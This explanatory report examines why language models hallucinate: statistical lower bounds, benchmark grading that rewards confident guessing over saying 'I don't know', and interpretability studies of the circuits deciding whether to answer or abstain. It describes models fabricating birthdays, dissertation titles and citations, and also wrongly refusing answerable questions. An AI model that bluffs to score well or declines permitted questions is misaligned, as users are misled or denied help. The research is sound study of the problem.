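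The singleton argument also implies that a model's wrong answers will vary. A calibrated model that never saw a person's birthday in training gives no date much more probability than another, so repeated sampling produces different dates. These are confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and the three dates from DeepSeek-V3 fit this pattern. The argument does not explain why a model would always give the same wrong figure for how much of the brain people use. Kalai and colleagues attribute misconceptions like that to falsehoods in the training text, a problem they call "garbage in, garbage out".

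### The earlier proof and what it leaves out

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first linked singletons to hallucination. Its standard example is an invented sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this sort, nearly all of them will be false, because far more such sentences are false than true.

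Their simplest bound has the same shape as the later one:

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once)/n − miscalibration − 300 · |facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" responses, neither of which appears in the earlier model, and derives the result from the classification argument.

The bound also depends on a regularity assumption, which in its simplest form is that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. As *Innovation* (2026) restates the result, under such assumptions a calibrated model is bound to hallucinate only if the total probability of the facts missing from training exceeds an error term, which shrinks as the number of plausible unseen statements grows. When it does, the hallucination rate is roughly equal to that missing probability. One of the regularity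 assumptions can be dropped, but the error term then grows by a factor of n, which is a serious drawback for a web-sized corpus.

Kalai and Vempala say that their argument does not cover every error. They see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because rules determine the answers. They also see none for it to invent academic references, which were the best-known hallucinations when they wrote in 2023. Most papers are mentioned in many places (CVs, institutional web pages, several indexes), so few would appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one other possible cause of such errors, and they expect that different architectures or training methods could reduce them.

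Several of the simplifications make the floor conservative. Real training text contains falsehoods, which should add errors. The arbitrary-facts theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, which leaves out the problem of phrasing. Without that assumption, according to the paper, there should be more hallucinations. The earlier paper handled phrasing by defining calibration over the pieces of information in a text rather than its tokens.

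The theorem's assumption that prompts arrive in the same proportions as in the training text seems less safe. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic and say that one may expect even more errors when it fails, but errors could rise or fall. A model will do better than its singleton rate suggests if users mostly ask about famous people, and much worse if they mostly ask about their neighbours. The singleton rate is best read as a lower bound on the error rate for a type of fact, not as a forecast of how often a chatbot will mislead its users.

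### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training should be able to fix this. At that stage, developers can give up calibration and reward the model for saying "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage developers from doing this.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore scores 0.4 on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is only 1%. Abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, just as a student should never leave a blank in an exam without negative marking.

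If every wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average. Abstaining still scores 0, so the model should abstain.

The penalty doesn't have to be picked out of the air. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess made with confidence c scores c − (1 − c)k on average, which is positive only when c is greater than k/(1 + k). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set

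k = t / (1 − t).

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the rule into the instructions of each test question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because mistakes cost t/(1 − t) points, right answers earn 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Average score of a guess at 40% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence |
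|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Different uses call for different amounts of caution, and a stated threshold lets the same model guess freely in a pub quiz and hold back on a question about drug doses. If the penalty for errors is hidden, developers have to trade accuracy against errors without knowing what the penalty is, and no single model will be best for every penalty.

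The way wrong answers are scored can have a large effect on a leaderboard. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 right. Ordinary grading puts B ahead 70 to 60, although B has made 30 false statements and A has made none. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, A still has 60 points and B has 70 − 90 = −20.

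Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (collections of very hard questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, but its scoring guide may still place an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. The researchers therefore recommend changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination benchmarks, because a developer who does well on an honesty test may lose more on the other nine.

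This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. Measuring that would require post-training the same base model twice, once with ordinary grading and once with penalties for wrong answers, and comparing the error rates on new questions. The paper relies instead on the arithmetic and the survey of benchmarks. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid false statements, regardless of how leaderboards score models.

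The arithmetic also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. Part of the evidence that it may not comes from the same paper, since DeepSeek-V3 guessed at the birthday even though the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. Writing a threshold into the instructions will help only if training has tied the model's willingness to answer to how likely it is to be right. (How a network comes to answer or decline is partly a matter of its internal circuits.)

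Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. When a search finds nothing useful, the model must still guess or abstain, and ordinary grading favours guessing.

### New facts and reinforcement learning

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several post-training methods based on human or AI feedback reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A base model picks up these errors from its training text. Developers can identify them and train against them one by one, but they can't do the same for the birthdays of everyone who isn't famous.

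Some post-training makes confident wrong answers more common. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the effect of including facts that are new to the model in those examples. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, hallucination rates can fall at first and then rise as fine-tuning continues.

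A likely explanation is that the effect of a fine-tuning example depends on what the model already knows. Suppose the data contains a question about a stranger's birthday, with the answer 1 April. If the model learned the date in pretraining, the example trains it to recall a stored fact; otherwise, the example trains it to name a date when it has nothing to recall, and it may then do the same for other strangers. If that is right, a dataset can be harmless for one model and harmful for another, and a developer can't tell which by checking whether the answers are true. Because errors initially fall, measuring them during fine-tuning and stopping before they rise may be an easy precaution.

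Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for reaching right answers to problems that it works through at length. This helps a great deal where the answer follows from a method. "DEEPSEEK" contains one D, but when asked to count the Ds, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The task is awkward for language models because they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, reliably gets the right answer by writing the word out letter by letter.

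Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounting to a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the task well or hasn't learned to. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" or "his mind". Because the last two words are the same in both, the model can't distinguish the sentences and must be wrong at least half the time. A model that can look further back would do better, but more training examples wouldn't help the trigram model.

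Reasoning doesn't help in the same way with arbitrary facts. In the same paper, R1 was asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation without access to the web. It answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. The real dissertation has a different title and is from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. This is one response from one model, but we would expect the contrast from the theory, since reasoning can't recover a title that the parameters don't hold.

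Reasoning could also help by letting a model notice that it is unsure. Whether the model learns to act on this depends on the reward. If training gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for everything else, the calculation is the same as for benchmarks, and guessing earns more reward than abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite, is about an alternative in which models are trained to reason about their uncertainty.

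### Whether hallucination is inevitable

These results often appear beside the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call hallucination mathematically inevitable and offer several proofs.

One argument uses diagonalisation, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. We list all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We then define the "true" answers so that the answer to each question sᵢ differs from the one model hᵢ gives. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

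The construction is valid, but it shows only that right answers can be defined so that every model on the list gets at least one wrong. It gives no reason to think that the right answers about birthdays or drug targets have this property. Mohsin and colleagues note that the argument presupposes a ground truth defined outside the class of models. The proof also counts abstention as failure, because it defines the right answer on sᵢ to differ from whatever hᵢ outputs. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question therefore still "hallucinates" on sᵢ.

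They also claim that every model fails on infinitely many questions, but the printed proof has a minor error. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one question. This is easy to fix by assigning the questions in order to model 0, then models 0 and 1, then models 0, 1 and 2, and so on, but the objection about abstention still applies to the corrected proof.

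Another proof starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, combining it with a table of the right answers for those programs would produce such an algorithm. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many.

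That argument is sound for the model in the theorem, which must output either 0 or 1, but the conclusion fails if the model can decline to answer. A system could run each program for a million steps, report that the program halts if it does so in that time, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would often be unhelpful. Mohsin and colleagues partly concede this when they write that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", but incompleteness is not hallucination under this report's definition.

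Another argument concerns capacity. A model with a finite number of parameters can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, so it has to compress them, and compression loses detail. This is true and, unlike the halting problem, relevant to ordinary questions. But a limit on how many facts a model can hold doesn't force it to make up the ones it lacks.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable with a counterexample. A system that combines a database of fixed questions and answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Even this is a little too strong, since their theorem requires the base model to be calibrated and the facts to be hard to learn. Kalai and Vempala had already warned in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, despite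 the title, their lower bound should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

A fair objection to the counterexample is that nobody would want to use the database-and-calculator system as a chatbot. Theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), which Kalai and colleagues discuss, makes the trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping breadth more precise. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

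How many right answers a model loses by declining questions depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If its confidence were perfectly informative, it could decline the 40 it would get wrong and lose no right answers. If its confidence were uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.5, it could only decline at random. Declining half the questions would then remove about half its errors and half its right answers, leaving about 30 right and 20 wrong. Real models fall between these extremes. The practical dispute about whether confabulation is inevitable is mostly about where they fall, which theorems about halting programs or diagonal sequences cannot settle.

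### Errors and abstentions in late 2026

A single score can hide this trade-off. Every response to a factual question is right, wrong or an abstention, so a benchmark has to report at least two of the three shares. Accuracy alone favours model B from the example above, which guesses at everything. If models were ranked only by error rate, one that declined every question would come first. A developer can also cut a model's error rate sharply by making it decline more often, without teaching it any new facts.

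The same caution applies to some striking recent news about hallucination. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, the study repeated the original set-up and fitted a trend to show how much of the effect remained by September 2026. Twenty-two of the claims (44%) had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect was left. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger.

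One of the expired claims is that models invent references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely fabricated a citation, though some models still do. The claim that models miscount letters has also expired. The claim that they hallucinate in niche domains has weakened but not expired.

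This is roughly the pattern the statistical theory suggests. Kalai and Vempala said in 2023 that there was no statistical floor on errors in references and rule-governed answers, and these errors have mostly gone. Errors remain on niche facts, which are the most likely to appear once or never in training. This match is encouraging for the theory but hardly a test of it, because developers changed many things between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026. A model can stop inventing references because it has learned more of them, looks them up, or declines to give one when unsure, and a count of fabricated citations alone can't distinguish these causes.

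The study's results also call for some caution. It was published as a web page on 2 November 2026, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, defends this choice because months of peer review would probably have left the results out of date. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*, says that the expired claims lasted an average of about 16 months and that the analysis has not been peer-reviewed. The study also judges claims by trends across models, so a claim can count as expired while the effect is still strong in a particular model.

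Fabricated references have become more common in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, a Columbia University team found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed, a medical database, during the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The team's later study of science, engineering and computing papers found a smaller rise, from one in 1,600 papers in 2023 to one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026.

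These figures are compatible with the Stanford result because the two measure different things. Queen and Zou measure how often a given model fabricates a reference when someone requests a literature review. The audits count fabricated references in papers, which also depends on how many authors use a model, which model they use and whether they check its references. Maxim Topaz, who works on medical AI at Columbia, told *Nature* that the rise probably reflects wider use of language models, including older ones. Papers published early in 2026 also could not have benefited from models released that September. Yin finds that preprint moderation and journal publication filter out only a fraction of the errors.

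## How a model comes to answer instead of saying it does not know

DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Adam Kalai's birthday, but chatbots decline some questions of this kind. Researchers have begun to trace what makes a model answer or decline, and much of their account concerns names. Parts of the network respond to whether a name is familiar, and a familiar name makes an answer more likely even if the model lacks the fact requested.

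### Features for known and unknown names

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds its output to the activations, the numbers that represent the text at each token position. Many concepts overlap in these numbers. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and many features are active mainly on text about one recognisable thing.

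In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this tool on Google's Gemma 2 models. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong; they discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other.

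A few features in the middle layers separated the groups well for all four types of entity. One is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To see whether such features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations x:

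x_new = x + αd.

Without intervention, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B (2 billion parameters) declined some of the 100 test questions about unknown entities. With the unknown-name feature turned up, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

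The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no training in declining questions. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining produces the familiarity features and that post-training connects them to refusals. This seems plausible, since a base model needs to tell famous names from obscure ones to predict text about them.

The features also affect recall. Attention heads move information between token positions, and some carry facts from the end of a name to the position where the answer begins. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for known entities. Steering can therefore make a model decline to answer and also make it less able to answer.

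### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, traced which features influenced which on a given prompt, and checked the result by altering those features in the original model.

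Haiku completes the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it responds with an apology that it can't find a record of him. The apology traces back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt directly switch on this group, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect.

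Michael Jordan's name activates a different group of features, which Lindsey and colleagues label "known answer" and "known entity". These features suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default unless something it recognises switches that default off, so it can decline without detecting that it is ignorant.

This mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study, it declined to answer. Several of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. With the default of declining suppressed, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was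 a reasonable guess.

The interventions mostly fit this explanation:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known" features turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known" features turned down | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features turned up | Still doesn't decline |
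| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known" features turned up | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known" features turned down a long way | Eventually declines |

The third row shows a failed prediction. Lindsey and colleagues also report having to change the features by amounts that were large relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

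### Whether models use the features at normal strength

Large changes are a problem because they may bring parts of the network into play that don't ordinarily matter. The steering in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments added a vector about twice as long as the activations themselves. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and got the same strong effect. They then ran a gentler test, in which they took the value that a feature has on a question about an unknown entity and copied it into a matched question about a known one. They measured

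share transferred = (rise in abstention after copying) / (abstention on unknown − abstention on known).

Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the feature raises the 10% to 15%, it produces 5 points of the 50-point difference, a share of 0.1. A share of 1 would mean that the feature alone accounts for the difference.

The share was small for both published features. Abstention rose substantially only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its range on ordinary text. A separate direction for refusing instructions had an effect at values within its ordinary range, so the test can detect an effect.

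Familiarity may still matter in a more spread-out form. Che and Li also tested a direction defined as the difference between a model's average activations on known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction in had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma 2 2B removing it had the larger effect. If several parts of a network carry the same information, removing one of them may change little. The steering results therefore show that these features can control refusals, but not how much a model relies on them when nobody intervenes.

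Some models also answer questions about unfamiliar names even though their activations distinguish those names from familiar ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve newer open models on real and fabricated Polish names. Activations separated the real names from the fabricated ones in all four model families, but only Gemma-4-12B spontaneously declined questions. Qwen3-14B answered anyway, and only 16% of its answers were right even for the most popular tenth of the names. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity direction raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the opposite way cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero.

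Two models that know about the same amount can differ greatly in how often they make things up. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave responses that matched the entity's description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, which implies that Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on about 3%. One possible explanation is that Gemma's post-training rewarded guessing more than Llama's did.

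### The margin between answering and abstaining

An unfamiliar name is only one reason to decline a question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice more generally by looking at the scores for the first token of the response. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "Unknown", and treated every other token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. For a question x, the margin is

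Δ(x) = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token).

When the margin Δ is positive, the leading answering token is more likely than the leading abstaining one, by a factor of exp(Δ/T) at temperature T. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, so at temperature 1 it was about 26 times as likely to start with the answering token as with the abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were responses that began as answers and then reversed.

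Nguyen and colleagues computed the margin for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). But it favoured an answer for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma-3 4B.

The models also made the opposite mistake. Averaging the published results over the ten models gives the following rates:

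| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable | Unanswerable, but the margin favours an answer | Answerable, but the margin favours abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer (unsolved problems, future events) | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage supplied doesn't contain it | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A document needed for one step is missing | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 27% | 29% |

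These models were as likely to decline a question they should have answered as to answer one they should have declined, even though the paper's subtitle is *Why Language Models Hallucinate Instead of Abstaining*. On MuSiQue, they were about four times as likely to make the first error as the second. This looks more like poor sorting of questions than a general bias towards answering. The cut-off for declining seems to suit some benchmarks better than others.

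### Finding the components behind the margin

Each attention head adds its output to the activations, and so does each MLP sublayer (the part of a layer that processes every token position separately). If the final rescaling of the activations is held fixed, the margin splits into a sum,

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x),

where v_k is the contribution of component k and κ collects a few leftover terms. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering.

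To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method called causal head gating. They put a dial on each of 72 to 87 promising components per model, which multiplies the component's output by a number between 0 and 1, and left the model's own weights alone. The procedure has three steps:

1. Tune the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
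2. Keep tuning while pushing every dial towards 1. Components whose dials stay closed anyway get the label "abstention-promoting".
3. Go back to the result of step 1 and push every dial towards 0. Components whose dials stay open get the label "commitment-promoting".

Nguyen and colleagues call the two labelled groups together the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components, and its contributions alone reproduce the sign of the margin in 88.4% of cases. The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier. By 70% of the way through the network, they outnumber the other group in all ten models, by ratios from 1.2 to 7.3. Nguyen and colleagues infer that support for answering builds up first and that a later correction is often too weak to overturn it.

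The labels complicate this account because they record whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not whether it pushes the model towards answering or abstaining. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. Its label is "abstention-promoting", although it pushes towards answering in both cases. By the same logic, a component that contributes −0.5 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would be "commitment-promoting", although removing it would make the model answer more.

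Something like this second case seems to be common. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The AUROC of the margin also fell by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed random components. They conclude that these components maintain the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions. That is a reasonable reading, but the components seem unlikely to be what drives the model to answer, since removing them makes it answer more.

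The other main evidence that the correction is weak comes from amplifying the components involved. Multiplying the output of abstention-promoting components by up to three cut the share of unanswerable questions on which the model favoured an answer from 30% to 20%, but also led it to refuse more answerable ones. Multiplying that output by a thousand left the share at about 26%, whereas multiplying the output of commitment-promoting components by a thousand almost eliminated wrongful refusals. Nguyen and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the abstention signal is intrinsically weaker.

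The intervention may instead be scrambling the output. Every token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, even nonsense, so scrambled output would nearly always be counted as answering. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the share fell from 38% to 15% at threefold amplification but was back at 38% at a thousandfold, as one would expect if the extreme setting disrupted the model. Amplifying random components by the same factor would help test this. Che and Li's objection to unnatural strengths also applies here.

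### A failure of control or of knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the network carries a signal that the question is unanswerable but the model answers anyway. Their best evidence is a small classifier they trained on the contributions of the circuit's components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did, and it cut wrongful refusals from 32% to 13%. A similar classifier trained on random components outside the circuit was correct 69.4% of the time, about the same as the margin. On two benchmarks not used in training, the circuit-based classifier's gain averaged 6.9 points.

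So the circuit holds information about answerability that is lost when the contributions are added up. This doesn't establish that the model fails to act on something it "knows", because the classifier learned from labelled examples and could have picked up on topics and wording typical of unanswerable questions.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one of the paper's two case studies, the question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, as many doctors probably would. The benchmark labels the question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, so the classifier gets credit for abstaining. In the other case, the question rests on the false premise that many of some party's key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not, which is close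 to what the passage states, but this counts as a failure to abstain.

The larger problem is that none of the three benchmarks tests for a fact that the model never learned. Nobody knows the answers to the unanswerable KUQ questions, and in the other two benchmarks the information is missing from the supplied text. The question about Kalai's birthday has an answer, but its wording doesn't show whether a particular model saw that answer in training. To decline because it doesn't know the answer, the model would need some signal about its own stored facts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

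The two problems can also look different in a model's output. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues designed to detect confabulations, had a mean AUROC of only about 0.53 on these benchmarks. A model that answers yes to the multiple sclerosis question may well answer yes every time, leaving no variation in meaning for semantic entropy to measure.

The work on names is more relevant to facts that a model never learned, and it gives the control account mixed support. Qwen3-14B fits the account quite well, since its activations separated fabricated names from real ones and it answered anyway. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.73, which of its attempted answers would be wrong. The Karpathy error fits badly because the familiarity signal itself favoured an answer, so acting on it more faithfully wouldn't have helped.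 In both cases the model also lacked the fact. This kind of error requires both a missing fact and a failure to decline, so it seems a mistake to describe it as only one of them.

### Larger and commercial models

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their procedure on Gemma-3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, and the classifier improved decisions there too, but both are still open models of moderate size. Outsiders can't run this kind of analysis on most commercial models because it requires access to the activations. Anthropic's own researchers were able to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their work covers a handful of prompts on one small model from 2024. It shows that a commercial system can have a default towards declining to answer, but not that newer or larger ones do.

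For other commercial models, the available evidence is about behaviour. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. These high rates are consistent with models that decline by default, but they could have other causes, such as training a model to abstain whenever its confidence is low. They also do not measure how many of the declined questions the models could have answered.

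## Why many phrasings of one answer distort word-level uncertainty

People who can't read a model's activations can still measure how much its answers vary. The simplest measure is word-level entropy, which is computed over exact strings. It adds together variation in what the model claims and variation in how it words the claim, but only the first bears on whether the model knows the answer.

### Splitting the entropy in two

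Let x be the question, S the exact string that the model produces and C the meaning of that string. If every string has exactly one meaning, then

H(S | x) = H(C | x) + H(S | C, x).

The left side is word-level entropy. H(C | x) is the entropy over meanings, which grows as the model spreads its answers over conflicting claims. H(S | C, x) is the entropy over wordings once we know which claim the model is making, averaged over claims weighted by their probabilities. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call H(C | x) semantic uncertainty and H(S | C, x) lexical uncertainty.

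The formula follows from counting the uncertainty about the pair (S, C) in two orders. Learning the string first resolves H(S | x) and leaves no uncertainty, because the string fixes the meaning. Learning the meaning first resolves H(C | x) and leaves uncertainty about the wording. Both orders end with the same knowledge, so the totals are equal.

Suppose model A always answers that the capital of France is Paris, using one of eight equally likely wordings. Model B is equally likely to name any of three cities and has one wording for each.

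| | Entropy over meanings | Entropy over wordings of a given meaning | Word-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | ln 8 = 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Model B | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

Word-level entropy ranks A as the less certain model, although A always names the right city and B names it at most one time in three. (A would get the same scores if it always named Rome, which would be a consistent error.)

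The same formula separates the two invented models from the start of this report, which both had a word-level entropy of 0.94. For the model that answers "Paris", "Rome" or "London", all of the entropy is over meanings. For the model that answers "Paris", "It's Paris" or "London", the two wordings of Paris have a combined probability of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the entropy over meanings is only 0.33. The other 0.62 or so comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

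Differences in wording distort word-level uncertainty because they raise the scores of some questions more than others. The answer to a question about what a protein does can be phrased in many more ways than the answer to a question that asks for a year. If wording added the same amount to every score, such as 2.08, the ranking of the questions would not change, and neither would the AUROC.

Farquhar and colleagues asked a version of Llama 2 which sector of construction includes refineries, power generation, mills and manufacturing plants. The answers all named the industrial sector (one called it "heavy industrial") but were otherwise worded differently. Word-level entropy wrongly predicted a confabulation, while semantic entropy did not.

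### Probability split among synonyms

The same problem affects the probability of a single answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) studies multiple-choice tests in which a language model picks the option with the highest probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so the model can pick "Puddle" instead.

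In surface form competition, different strings for one concept compete for a fixed total of probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the option is written as "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability.

Their remedy divides out how likely a wording is in any case:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | a generic lead-in),

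where the lead-in is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after the lead-in as well, so its rarity roughly cancels out.

To check that competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test about causes and effects. The model normally compares two endings to "The bar closed because", such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, it scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after each cause, so synonyms can't compete.

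In the original version, GPT-3 assigned "it was 3 AM" about 55 times the probability of "it was 3:30AM" (log-probabilities of about −16 and −20), though the two explain the closure equally well. In the reversed version, the ending had a log-probability of about −12 with either phrase.

The effect on accuracy was less clear. Averaged over the eight models in the published results, plain probability was correct 71.9% of the time on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while the corrected score was correct 74.8% of the time on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does worse. This test only modestly supports that conclusion, although the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

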